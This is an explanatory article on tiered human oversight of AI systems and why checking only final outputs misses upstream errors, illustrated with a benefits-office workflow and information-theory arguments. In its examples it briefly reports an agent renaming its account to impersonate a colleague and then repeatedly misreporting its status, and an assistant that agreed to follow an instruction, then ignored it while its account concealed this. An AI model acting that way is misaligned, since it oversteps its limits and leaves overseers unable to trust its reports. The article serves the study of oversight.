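# Tiered human oversight of AI systems, and why checking only the final output misses earlier errors

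## What does it mean for a person to oversee an AI system that works in steps?

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does, judging what it produces and stepping in when something goes wrong. Public bodies and companies use automated systems to decide, or help decide, who receives a welfare benefit, a loan, a job or a diagnosis, and they often assign a person to oversee the system as a safeguard. Sometimes the law requires this, as Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act does for high-risk AI systems. Many such systems work in steps, each using the output of an earlier one. The person who checks the final result may see very little of the steps that led to it, such as reading documents, choosing rules and doing calculations.

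### Oversight and control

Definitions of oversight differ more in wording than in substance. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as people monitoring an AI system's operation and output, and intervening when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for action. They judge oversight by how much rarer or less severe it makes harm, so a sign-off that never changes an outcome would score poorly. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, focuses on oversight while a system is in use. Its briefing on automated decisions, *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), treats this real-time stage as the most consequential because a person can still stop an output before it takes effect.

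Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, would call much of that control. Control is operational, happens before or while a system runs, and aims to prevent failures. Examples are a programmed limit on the dose an infusion pump may deliver and a person who must approve an action before the system takes it. Oversight either comes after the event or belongs to policy and governance. It aims to detect failures, repair them, or give somebody a reason to prevent the next one, as with appeals against automated judgments and reports of near misses. They call the two together *supervision*. Oversight that aims to prevent harm needs some form of control to be effective. For example, an alarm about strange payments does little unless somebody can stop the payments.

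Whether a person's role counts as control or oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end who rejects bad products. The inspector oversees the work after the fact if the system includes only the machines, but is a control inside the system if it includes the inspector too. An official who approves finished letters before they go out is in the same position, because the machine has finished its work but the harm has not yet happened. Policy texts mostly use "oversight" for both. Manheim and Homewood worry that this vagueness makes it hard to design or test anything. Their concern is reasonable, but the broad use does little damage as long as one also states what the person does and when.

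Another set of terms describes the person's role. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) defined them for robotic weapons, but they also fit office software fairly well. With a human *in the loop*, the system acts only on a person's command. With a human *on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can override it. With humans *out of the loop*, the system acts without any human input. Many organisations sort their AI decisions into supervised, managed and autonomous tiers, which follow roughly the same division.

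These labels describe a person's formal role. Human Rights Watch counted some on-the-loop weapons as fully autonomous because the supervision was so limited. Manheim and Homewood similarly object that putting a person in the loop to approve a decision a computer has already settled only makes an automated process appear to have oversight. They also criticize schemes that rank systems by their degree of autonomy. These schemes use a military model in which an actor observes, orients, decides and acts, but they focus mainly on deciding and acting. Manheim and Homewood argue that the known failures occur mostly in orientation, the stage at which observations are interpreted. A person can have full power to decide and still be relying on a machine's interpretation of the situation.

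### Chains

A *chain* is the sequence of steps by which a system turns inputs into a decision or action, with each step using the results of earlier ones. Chains are older than modern AI, and a set of hand-written rules can form one. The EDPS points out that even a system that only makes recommendations has usually already decided which data matter and what to infer from them, so the recommendation a user receives depends on a series of smaller decisions.

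Many newer chains run on large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text and produce text in response to instructions. *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, divides these chains into two kinds. In a *workflow*, the steps follow a path that was coded in advance. The simplest kind of workflow is prompt chaining, where each call to the model processes the output of the previous call. For example, one call writes an outline, a test checks the outline, and the next call writes the document. In an *agent*, the model chooses the steps as it goes. It picks a tool, reads the result, and picks the next action, until it finishes or reaches a stopping condition such as a maximum number of rounds. Developers use agents when they can't predict how many steps a task will take. According to Anthropic, agents cost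 more and their errors can compound.

An overseer can map the steps of a workflow before it handles its first case and decide where checks belong. An agent's sequence of steps exists only once the run has happened, so an overseer needs a record of the run, called the *trace*, to know what the agent did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines the trace as the complete record of a run, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and distinguishes it from the *outcome*, the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may finish with the message that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

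### A benefits letter

Imagine a benefits office that handles claims with a workflow of five steps:

1. Read the claimant's income from the documents.
2. Find the rule that applies.
3. Compute the entitlement.
4. Draft the decision.
5. Write the letter.

One claimant's employer pays him every two weeks. Step 1 copies the amount correctly from his payslip but records it as weekly income, so he appears to earn twice what he does. Step 2 finds the right rule for the recorded income, step 3 applies it correctly, step 4 drafts a decision that matches the calculation, and step 5 turns the draft into a letter that is clear and consistent but wrong. A caseworker must approve every letter before it leaves the office, but she sees only the letter.

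*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines three terms in ways that much of the field still uses. A *failure* is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the established or supposed cause of an error. In the benefits office, the failure is the delivery of a wrong letter, and the error is the false entry for weekly income. The fault is whatever made step 1 misread the payslip, perhaps instructions that omit pay periods. Such a fault can lie dormant for months while every claimant sends a weekly payslip, then become active with the first fortnightly one.

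An error does not always lead to a failure. Avižienis and colleagues separate a system's external state, which a user can perceive at its interface, from its internal state, which is everything else. Most faults first cause errors in the internal state, and many of those errors never reach the external state. A later step may overwrite the bad value or not use it, or redundancy in the system may compensate for it. An error that is present but undetected is *latent*. It spreads when one component passes a wrong result to the next. The first component has then failed, and its failure is an external fault for the second. Steps 2 to 5 can therefore have worked properly even though the system failed. An *upstream error* is a mistake made at an earlier step, or in the instructions or data, and carried forward by later steps. For the caseworker, the interface is the letter, and the income entry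 is part of the internal state. She is doing an *output-only review*, in which the reviewer sees the final output but not the inputs or steps that produced it.

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, apply these definitions to agents and add that unaltered data can still mislead an agent, because the data's value depends on their source and meaning. An ordinary integrity check misses this problem because it only tests whether stored data have changed since they were saved. The same is true of the income entry, although the benefits system is only a workflow. The digits match the payslip and the field has the right format, but the mistake is in what the number stands for.

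Wang and colleagues also describe a failure that developed over several steps. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, the agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was still waiting for a reply, and the run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied. Wang and colleagues observe that no single step is a familiar model error and that the damage comes from the way the steps connect. A supervisor who read only the last status message would have seen that the agent was waiting for a reply, but not that it had renamed its own account and messaged the wrong person.

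### When to step in, and what to see

Reviewers are also prone to *automation bias*, which is easy to confuse with the caseworker's problem. It is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when there is evidence against it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) defines it as over-reliance on automated recommendations. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) quotes an older description, in which people use the machine's result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The EDPS argues that if a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated, no matter who signs it.

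The caseworker may or may not have this bias, but it makes no difference to the outcome, because nothing on her desk contradicts the letter. A colleague who distrusts computers entirely could read the same page twice and still approve it, unless his distrust led him to ask for the payslip. If the payslip were open beside the letter, bias would begin to matter, because there would then be evidence to overlook. Training in scepticism and access to documents therefore solve different problems, and an office can easily provide training when its staff need the documents.

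Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can serve it only if she meets four conditions: *causal power* (an action that would change the result), *epistemic access* (enough knowledge of the situation to know when to act and how), self-control, including the ability to keep paying attention, and intentions that fit the role. The caseworker can refuse the letter, and we can suppose that she is attentive and wants claimants to receive what the law gives them. But she lacks epistemic access, which on this account is enough to make her oversight ineffective. Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person who meets the other conditions but lacks the knowledge is not morally responsible for the outcome. If they are right, the caseworker is not to blame, even if her office names her as the responsible reviewer.

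Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described this difficulty in 1983. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she wrote that a person cannot check in real time whether a computer is following its rules correctly, and can only judge at some higher level whether its decisions are "acceptable". The letter is acceptable in that sense. Manheim and Homewood put the ability to detect failures before every other requirement of oversight, but the caseworker never receives the documents needed to detect the failure involving the fortnightly payslip.

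The timing of oversight also matters. The caseworker can prevent the harm before the letter goes out, but after six months of low payments she can only arrange back payments. Some automated systems, such as those that control fuel injection in a car, run too fast for anyone to intervene. A person doesn't have to step in on every case, either. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from *systemic* oversight, in which people watch results over many cases and change the system, and from *compliance* oversight, in which they enforce legal and contractual duties. The EDPS wants systems to alert a person when a case needs attention, such as when income records conflict with the income declared in a welfare claim. No step in the five-step chain makes that comparison, so the caseworker would get no alert. Even if she did, an alert that showed her only the letter would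 give her no information about the conflict. Any arrangement for oversight therefore has to specify both when a person steps in and what that person can see.

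## What are the supervised, managed and autonomous tiers, and how is a decision assigned to one?

An organisation that uses oversight tiers sets in advance, for each kind of decision, whether a person must approve every case, handles some cases, or does not routinely review any.

In the *supervised tier*, the system prepares a decision, but nothing takes effect until a person approves, changes or rejects it. If nobody responds, the case waits. Waiting is the safe outcome when the system proposes to take something away, but less so when a claimant needs a first payment and the caseworker is absent. The person who approves the decision is accountable for it, together with the organisation that gave her the task.

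In the *managed tier*, the system acts first, within limits that people have set. If a rule or score flags a case, the system passes it to a person, which is called *escalation*. Staff decide the escalated cases, check samples of the others, and can stop the system or reverse what it has done. If nobody responds to an escalated case, it should wait or go to somebody else. Other cases take effect without waiting for a person. Whoever decides an escalated case is responsible for that decision, and the manager who set the limits is responsible for what happens within them.

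In the *autonomous tier*, nobody routinely reviews individual decisions. People set limits, watch totals such as the amount paid out each day, and investigate incidents. The system never waits for a reply, so an error can continue until a total looks strange or somebody complains. The organisation and whoever authorised it to run the system this way are responsible. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language-model applications, divides responsibility along similar lines. In its framework, the professional and the deploying organisation both answer for the review of an output, and the organisation alone answers for audits, incidents and redress.

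### The names are not standard

No published scheme seems to use exactly these three names, and the meaning of "supervised" varies. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026) uses it to mean that a person approves a whole plan, such as restructuring a program, and the AI can then make dozens of changes without asking again. He calls approval of each single action "assisted". Reavis runs the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and offers his six levels as a draft for discussion.

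Sources use "supervised" to mean different things. AWS's *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for people who build agents, describes a "supervised mode" in a programming tool called Kiro. In that mode, a person reviews each action before it takes effect. HiveMQ's *Set Human Oversight*, the manual for an agent builder from a company whose software connects industrial machines, allows a supervised action to go ahead without review. The agent asks for a review, waits five minutes by default, and, if nobody responds, acts as if a person had approved. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) uses "supervision" for low-risk systems that work by themselves while people monitor them and step in when something looks wrong.

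The nearest equivalents in three of these schemes are roughly as follows:

| Tier | AWS | HiveMQ | Reavis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | approve | controlled | assisted (each action), supervised (whole plan) |
| Managed | notify | supervised | conditional |
| Autonomous | autonomous | autonomous | high autonomy |

HiveMQ's software classes an action as "supervised" if the default after a timeout is to continue, and as "controlled" if the default is to reject it. AWS recommends sending unanswered requests to a second reviewer or falling back on a safe default. When a contract or policy says that a person supervises a system, it is therefore worth asking what happens if that person doesn't reply.

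### From ten levels to four functions

Grading automation is an idea much older than language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied how people and computers could share control of underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the greatest depths at which they could work, and nobody could yet build a robot that did one-of-a-kind jobs on the seabed by itself. The compromise was *supervisory control*, in which a machine works alone for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it and sometimes takes over or reprograms it.

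Their work became famous for its ten-level scale. In the best-known version, the person does everything at level 1. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto the action before it goes ahead, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. HiveMQ's supervised lane, with its five-minute wait, is close to level 6. Sheridan said in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

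A single number doesn't show which part of the work the machine is doing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer chooses a level of automation for each function separately. The main criterion is how automation affects the person, including her workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skills. The secondary criteria are the automation's reliability and the severity of its consequences.

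The benefits office from the previous section shows why the division matters. Reading the payslip is gathering, while finding the rule and computing the entitlement are analysis. The caseworker has to approve the letter, so the office can truthfully call the decision supervised. But nobody supervises the gathering or the analysis, which run at something like level 10. A tier label on the decision alone describes only the last part of the chain and leaves out the first step, where the mistake about the fortnightly payslip happened.

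### Roles and lanes

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by what the user does, and illustrates them with a request for a research report on generative AI in the United States. An *operator* plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the tasks with the agent and can take over any of them. A *consultant* gives opinions when the agent, which leads the work, asks for them. An *approver* is contacted only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

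Despite the name, an approver in this scheme is closer to the managed tier than to the supervised one, because the agent settles most matters alone. The agent may ask a consultant how she wants the report formatted, whereas it picks a format for an approver and asks her to confirm it. The caseworker in the benefits office is like an approver, since she receives a finished proposal and can say yes or no.

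HiveMQ attaches its lanes to actions, so one agent can use all three. In the manual's example, an agent in a factory logs its observations autonomously, adjusts a quality threshold under supervision, and needs explicit approval to stop the production line. A lane is easier to enforce than a role, because software can hold back a specific action until a person has answered. But roles cover more of the chain, because a collaborator or consultant sees the plan before the work starts and can object to intermediate results. The lanes offer little of that kind. HiveMQ lets a person review the agent's interpretation of the data before it plans any actions, but the agent doesn't wait for the answer. The platform stores the reply to adjust later reasoning, which is too late for the current case.

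Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable an agent is. A very capable agent might still have to ask before each step, and a simple one can run unattended if it can only do arithmetic. So an organisation has to justify the tier it chooses for a decision by more than the system's skill at the task.

### Assigning a decision to a tier

Severity is the main criterion in most schemes. HiveMQ advises users to judge an action by the widest effect it can have rather than its typical effect, since changing a threshold on one sensor is very different from changing it across a whole site. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a scheme for AI-written code in regulated industries, sets explicit rules based on severity. A person must approve the release of code with direct impact, and of code with indirect impact if it also involves personal data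 or irreversible effects. Code that scores low on every count is released automatically and monitored afterwards. For work classed as strategic, a person must approve the approach before the agent writes anything, and later the release.

Reversibility is separate from severity. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, sorts actions into four classes: those with no external effect, those a system can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an action's reversibility doesn't depend on who authorised it. It also matters whether anyone outside the system acts on the result before a correction arrives, which is why HiveMQ treats an email to a customer as effectively irreversible. Even if a benefits office repays money it wrongly withheld, the claimant may already have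 missed a rent payment.

High volume and speed create pressure to assign decisions to looser tiers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the view that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of them. HiveMQ warns that a constant stream of requests can reduce the attention each one gets, and that requests may expire overnight before anyone sees them. Kandikatla and Radeljić note that review can cause dangerous delays in a medical emergency. These constraints are real, but except in emergencies they mostly reflect how many staff are available and when, and they don't make an error any less harmful. An office with too few caseworkers to read its refusal letters has a much stronger reason to hire people or slow down than to stop reading the letters.

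Novel cases need a stricter tier because past performance is a poor guide to them. Some systems use a confidence score to find doubtful cases. In HiveMQ's software the score runs from 0 to 1, and an organisation can require, say, at least 0.95 for an action to stay in the autonomous tier. But a language model's score for its own work is no substitute for measured reliability, which is how often the system is right when its output is checked against the correct answer. The step that misread the fortnightly payslip, for example, could easily have produced a high score.

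The benefits office might assign a refusal or cut to the supervised tier, because it can do serious harm that a later payment only partly repairs. A small increase after a confirmed change of rent might go in the managed tier. The system could apply increases up to a set amount at once and escalate cases where the new figure conflicts with other records, while staff check a sample. Confirming that a document has arrived could be autonomous, since a mistaken confirmation usually does little harm and the office can correct it with another message. If the confirmation also started a deadline after which the claim would close, it would need a stricter tier.

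Reading the payslip is harder to assign to a tier. It has no external effect by itself, which puts it in *R-BED*'s mildest class, and it happens thousands of times and seems routine. An office that assigned tiers action by action would probably make it autonomous, and would then base its supervised decisions on figures that nobody had checked. A better rule would be to judge a step by the most serious decision that depends on it. This extends HiveMQ's advice about the widest effect from actions to the steps that lead to them.

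### Promotion and demotion

The Singapore Consensus recommends that autonomy be "earned rather than granted by default". Developers should use data on an agent's past performance to decide when to relax approval, rather than fix its level of autonomy permanently. HiveMQ's software, by contrast, lets a new agent carry out every action immediately until someone configures it to require approval, although the manual recommends approval for high-risk actions until the agent has a long track record that the user trusts.

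How to establish such a record is less clear. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it misses the required success rate, a person gives it a little help, such as approvals and rejections, and more in each later round until it passes. The least help with which it passes determines its level. This would show how much help the agent needs on the test tasks, but before an organisation removes its reviewers, it also has to know whether they were catching errors. A low override rate can't establish that, because reviewers who miss errors also rarely override. *R-BED* gives credit for human oversight only if somebody has planted errors in a realistic workload and measured how many the reviewers find. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sets a similar condition for its tier in which a human approves every material action.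 A system qualifies only if the approval log shows that the approvals were substantive, and a setting that requires approval isn't enough.

Reavis would require more senior approval for each increase in autonomy. The owner of a business process could authorise an AI that asks before each action, but a formal review board would have to authorise one that acts within boundaries, and senior executives would have to accept the risk of one that people only monitor. He suggests reviewing the most closely controlled systems once a year and the highly autonomous ones perhaps every week.

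Demotion can be faster. Reavis suggests that a system which normally acts within boundaries could automatically drop to needing approval for each action if it behaves strangely or during a security incident. This only works if people are available to approve the actions, and an organisation that promoted a system to save staff may no longer have them. Feng and colleagues propose certificates, issued by an outside body, that state the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given model, prompts, tools and environment. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new setting, the certificate lapses and the developer has to apply for renewal. A new payslip format would likewise change the environment of a benefits workflow, and the system's record on old formats is weak evidence of how it will read the new one.

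*Toward Adaptive Categories* (Engin and Hand, 2025) argues that fixed tiers are no longer sufficient on their own because agents blur the boundaries between them. It proposes tracking how decision authority, autonomy and accountability shift between people and machines over time. Setting the tier for each action and changing it with the evidence meets part of this objection. But a stricter tier is not always safer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* notes that a well-built system in the paper's highest autonomy tier, with a tested way of returning to a safe state, may be safer than a system one tier lower with an unreliable human fallback.

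### What deployed agents do

Reavis estimates, from conversations and industry surveys, that most organisations deploying agents have no formal classification of autonomy. The best evidence on actual practice is in *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), for which Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, picked out 86 systems in use or in a pilot, and interviewed the teams behind 20 deployed systems. Of the systems in the survey, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. To check whether outputs were correct, 74% relied on people, and 52% used a language model as a judge, often alongside people.

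These percentages come from small samples. Only 60 respondents answered the question about steps and 31 the one about checking, so the 74% represents about 23 systems. Many respondents came from the researchers' own networks and events, and the data are from April to November 2025, which is old for this technology. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the figures as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

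Sixteen of the 20 teams interviewed used structured workflows, and only one let its agent explore freely, inside a closed test environment. Several of the teams' oversight arrangements resemble the tiers. In one company, an agent recommends fixes for system failures and engineers approve them before they take effect, as in the supervised tier. Other teams have a language model score each response, then send low-scoring responses to experts and check a random sample of the high-scoring ones, as in the managed tier.

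Pan and colleagues describe the people in these systems as final verifiers of the agent's output. One team's agent prepares requests for insurance approval in healthcare. On its own, it looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary and identifies risks. Errors may be discovered only much later, through financial losses or delays for patients. Keeping the number of steps low gives only partial protection. The benefits workflow has just five steps, which would put it among the more cautious systems in the survey, but its error occurred in the first step.

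### What the person sees

Chaturvedi and colleagues found that papers across the literature they reviewed call for a human in the loop without specifying what that person reviews, when, with what information and with what authority. Tier schemes usually cover the timing and often the authority, but they give much less guidance on the information. In one of HiveMQ's examples, the agent gives the old and new values of a quality threshold and asks the operator whether the change was appropriate, but includes none of the measurements that led to it.

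Three sources are partial exceptions. Gaube and colleagues separate the layer in which people and AI do a task from the layer in which others oversee it, and map the information that flows between the two for monitoring and intervention. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* lists the evidence each tier should produce, including test results and a record of how the agent generated the code. AWS comes closest to specifying what a reviewer should receive. It lists a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, an assessment of the impact and the history of the run, but omits source documents, such as the payslip the caseworker needs.

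## Why can a final output hide an error made earlier?

A final output is evidence of an earlier mistake only if it would probably have looked different without the mistake. In the benefits office, the letter has the correct format, legal paragraphs and arithmetic whether or not step 1 read the payslip correctly, and the caseworker doesn't know what the amount should be.

### What a normal-looking letter is worth

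Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, an overview of how to interpret medical tests, sets it out in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If the evidence is equally likely either way, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* describes a test with a ratio of 1 as having "no diagnostic value". The formula doesn't depend on effort, so if a letter is equally likely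 with and without the error, a caseworker who studies it for an hour should end up with the same odds as one who glances at it.

Suppose that step 1 misreads the income in 2% of cases, and that the letter looks normal in 90% of misread cases and 95% of correct ones. (These figures are invented.) The prior odds of a misread income are 1 to 49. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.95, so the posterior odds are about 1 to 52. Seeing a normal-looking letter therefore lowers the chance of a misread income from 2% to about 1.9%.

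A reviewer who sees the payslip and the system's recorded income alongside the letter can check whether the recorded income matches the payslip. If the two appear to match in 5% of misread cases and 99% of correctly read ones, a match lowers the chance of a misreading from the initial 2% to about 0.1%, and a mismatch raises it to about 66%.

| What the caseworker sees | If misread | If correct | Likelihood ratio | Chance of a misreading afterwards |
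|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-looking letter | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 1.9% |
| Odd-looking letter | 10% | 5% | 2 | 3.9% |
| Payslip matches | 5% | 99% | 0.05 | 0.1% |
| Payslip does not match | 95% | 1% | 95 | 66% |

If 20 of 1,000 cases had misread incomes, about 51 of the 1,000 letters would look odd. By investigating all of the odd letters, the caseworker would find 2 of the misread incomes and approve the cases with the other 18. With the payslips, she would investigate about 29 mismatches and find 19 of the 20 misread incomes.

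A *mark* here means the difference an error makes to what a reviewer sees. An error leaves no mark if the reviewer would be just as likely to see the same thing without it. It leaves a faint mark if the likelihoods differ a little, as with the look of the letter, and a plain mark if they differ enormously, as with a payslip that contradicts the record. Most of the disagreement about what reviewers can catch comes from people thinking of errors that leave different marks.

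The fortnightly payslip shows the error clearly only if the caseworker compares the pay periods as well as the amounts. If she compared only the amounts, she would see a match, and the ratio would again be near 1 even though she had the payslip open.

### Why later steps can't restore the information

Information theory has a general version of this argument. The *entropy* of X, written H(X), measures how uncertain somebody is about X, in bits. The *mutual information* I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) is the amount by which learning Y reduces that uncertainty on average. Let X be whether step 1 made an error, Y everything the system holds after step 1, including the payslip and the recorded income, and Z the finished letter. The later steps work only from Y, so anyone who knows Y learns nothing more about X from Z. Variables related in this way form a Markov chain, X → Y → Z, and the *data processing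 inequality* then holds:

I(X; Y) ≥ I(X; Z)

The output (Z) carries no more information about the error (X) than the intermediate state (Y) did. *Information and Coding Theory* (Tulsiani, 2025) proves this in a few lines. First, knowing both Y and Z gives exactly as much information about X as knowing Y alone. Second, forgetting Y and keeping only Z can't, on average, reduce uncertainty about X. The same limit applies to the reviewer's verdict, which depends on the letter. Unless she brings in knowledge from elsewhere, her verdict can't carry more information about the error than the letter does.

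The inequality sets an upper limit, but doesn't by itself show that a chain loses information. In one of Tulsiani's exercises, someone tosses a coin many times to estimate its bias. The number of heads keeps everything the tosses can reveal about the bias, even though it leaves out their order. A short output can therefore be as good as the full record if it keeps all the information relevant to the question.

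The benefits letter reveals very little about whether step 1 misread the income. With the invented figures above, the uncertainty about that is about 0.14 bits. Knowing whether the letter looks normal removes about 0.0006 bits, less than half a percent of it, while comparing the payslip with the record removes about 0.10 bits, nearly three quarters. Fano's inequality converts the remaining uncertainty, H(X|Z), into a minimum rate of wrong guesses. For a yes-or-no question, it is H₂(p) ≥ H(X|Z), where p is the probability of guessing wrong and H₂(p) is the entropy of an event with that probability. For a check of the letter's appearance, p is at least about 1.99%, almost the same as the 2% error rate of a caseworker who approved every letter unread.

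The software researchers Clark and Hierons measure how much information a function loses by subtracting the entropy of its output from the entropy of its input. They call this *squeeziness* and found that it correlates strongly with a function's tendency to hide faults, according to *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018). For example, a claimant's income that could take any of 1,024 equally likely values would hold 10 bits of information, while a letter that said only "granted" or "refused" would hold at most 1.

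Summaries squeeze too, and they can mislead a reviewer even when no step has made a mistake. Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Policy Violations*, call this *context collapse* and illustrate it with an insurance application. The intake step records five facts that matter:

- an ambiguous class code, which affects the rate
- an unverified sprinkler certificate
- a large earlier loss, still under investigation
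- a gap in coverage
- a broker's note about pending litigation

Each later step condenses what it received. At first, the summaries still give the exact loss, $180,000, but leave out the words "under investigation". The underwriter, who has to approve the application, receives a packet with only the class code in it and approves. She would have referred the case if she had seen the full submission. Checking each step would not have caught the problem, because such a check can only test whether a summary is faithful to the previous one, and every summary was.

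Kurady and colleagues argue that even a perfectly sceptical underwriter would have approved, because the text she read no longer contained the facts she needed. This is true by construction in their invented example, which doesn't show how often it happens in real insurance offices. They also cite measurements by Lee and colleagues, who found that facts that set the context fell from 25% of the source to 9% after a single compression, and that longer summaries hardly reduced the number of changed decisions.

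Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, applies the data processing inequality to people who read an AI assistant's account of its own work. The assistant was told to open files one at a time. It typically agreed, then often processed them all in a single batch. Nine non-expert raters saw only the text of 29 pairs of sessions. In 15 cases the assistant had followed the instructions, and the majority of raters identified none of them. AI judges reading the same text were right 40–53% of the time on average, where guessing would give about 33%. A program that scored the log of tool calls was right at least 95% of the time.

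The evidence for the log's advantage is convincing, but the inequality doesn't establish Shin's conclusion that no reader of the text, human or machine, could reliably detect the difference. It limits how much information about the difference the text can contain, but doesn't show that the text contains none. AI judges did better than guessing, which suggests that the text contained a slight trace of it. The study is also small, has a single author and tested models that are now old.

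### Right outputs from wrong steps

Sometimes an error stays hidden because the output is correct anyway. *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a short program that should add 2 to a number and then take the remainder after dividing by 4. A faulty line multiplies by 3 instead of adding 2. If the input is 5, the faulty program gets 15 instead of 7, but both leave a remainder of 3, so the output is still correct. If the input is 4, it gets 12 instead of 6, and the final output is 0 instead of 2, which reveals the error.

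They then looked for the same effect in real bugs. In 258,372 runs of single methods, the small units that make up a program, they found no case in which a bug corrupted the internal state without affecting the result. In 528 runs of a whole program, 11.4% had a corrupted state and a correct output, and 80.3% had a wrong output. A longer run gives a bad value more chances to disappear, and Jahangirova and colleagues recommend checking intermediate steps when testing whole systems. The 11.4% is a rough figure, since 41 of the 60 hidden cases came from a single bug. The 80.3% doesn't measure how often reviewers would notice an error, because the researchers compared each faulty output with the repaired program's output, and the caseworker has no correct letter to compare with hers.

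Language models do the same in mathematics. In an example from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), a model computes x = −5 where the correct value is 5, but the question asks only for |x|, so the answer is right. For *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), experts checked the reasoning behind models' answers to olympiad-type problems. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct final answer 80.1% of the time and correct reasoning only 39.7% of the time. Newer models may do much better, but someone who checked only the final answers couldn't tell whether the reasoning had improved.

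In the benefits office, this happens whenever a claimant's real income and his doubled income are both below the limit for a full payment. The letter is correct, so the caseworker is right to approve it. But the fault in step 1 remains, and one more approved letter makes the system seem reliable. The next claimant's letter could be wrong if doubling his income puts it over the limit.

A total can also stay right while the individual decisions behind it change. Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, studied faulty graphics processors that occasionally return wrong but ordinary-looking numbers. A model predicted which of 2,009 compounds would block hERG, a channel in heart cells whose blockage makes a drug dangerous. An agent then chose the 402 highest-scoring compounds to measure, and separately decided which of the 2,009 to test and which to advance without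 testing. In several runs the faulty numbers changed the list of 402, but each swap replaced one known blocker with another, so the list always contained 351 of them. Checking that count would not have revealed the fault. Meanwhile, two known blockers had advanced without a test. In the runs from the worse-affected processors, the agent had followed its decision rule correctly every time the faulty numbers changed a decision.

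### A hundred errors

Suppose 1,000 claims go through the five-step chain and each step makes an error in 2% of them. That gives 20 errors at each step, or 100 in total. A few claims will have more than one error, so if the errors are independent, about 96 claims have at least one. Suppose also that output-only review catches 20% of the errors from steps 1 to 3 and 70% of those from steps 4 and 5, the drafting and writing. These rates are illustrative, and real chains may not spread their errors evenly.

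| Where the error arose | Errors | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3 | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Steps 4 and 5 | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| Whole chain | 100 | 40 | 60 |

Of the 60 errors that get past the caseworker, 48 are early ones. But 28 of the 40 corrections in the office's log concern drafting and writing, so a manager who relied on the log would probably try to improve those last two steps, even though most of the errors come from the first three.

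Training the caseworker to read letters better would have a limited effect for the same reason. If she learned to catch every error from steps 4 and 5, she would catch 52 errors in all and still miss 48. To miss fewer, the office has to either give her some view of the early steps or test the recorded income before step 2 uses it.

### A second look at the same letter

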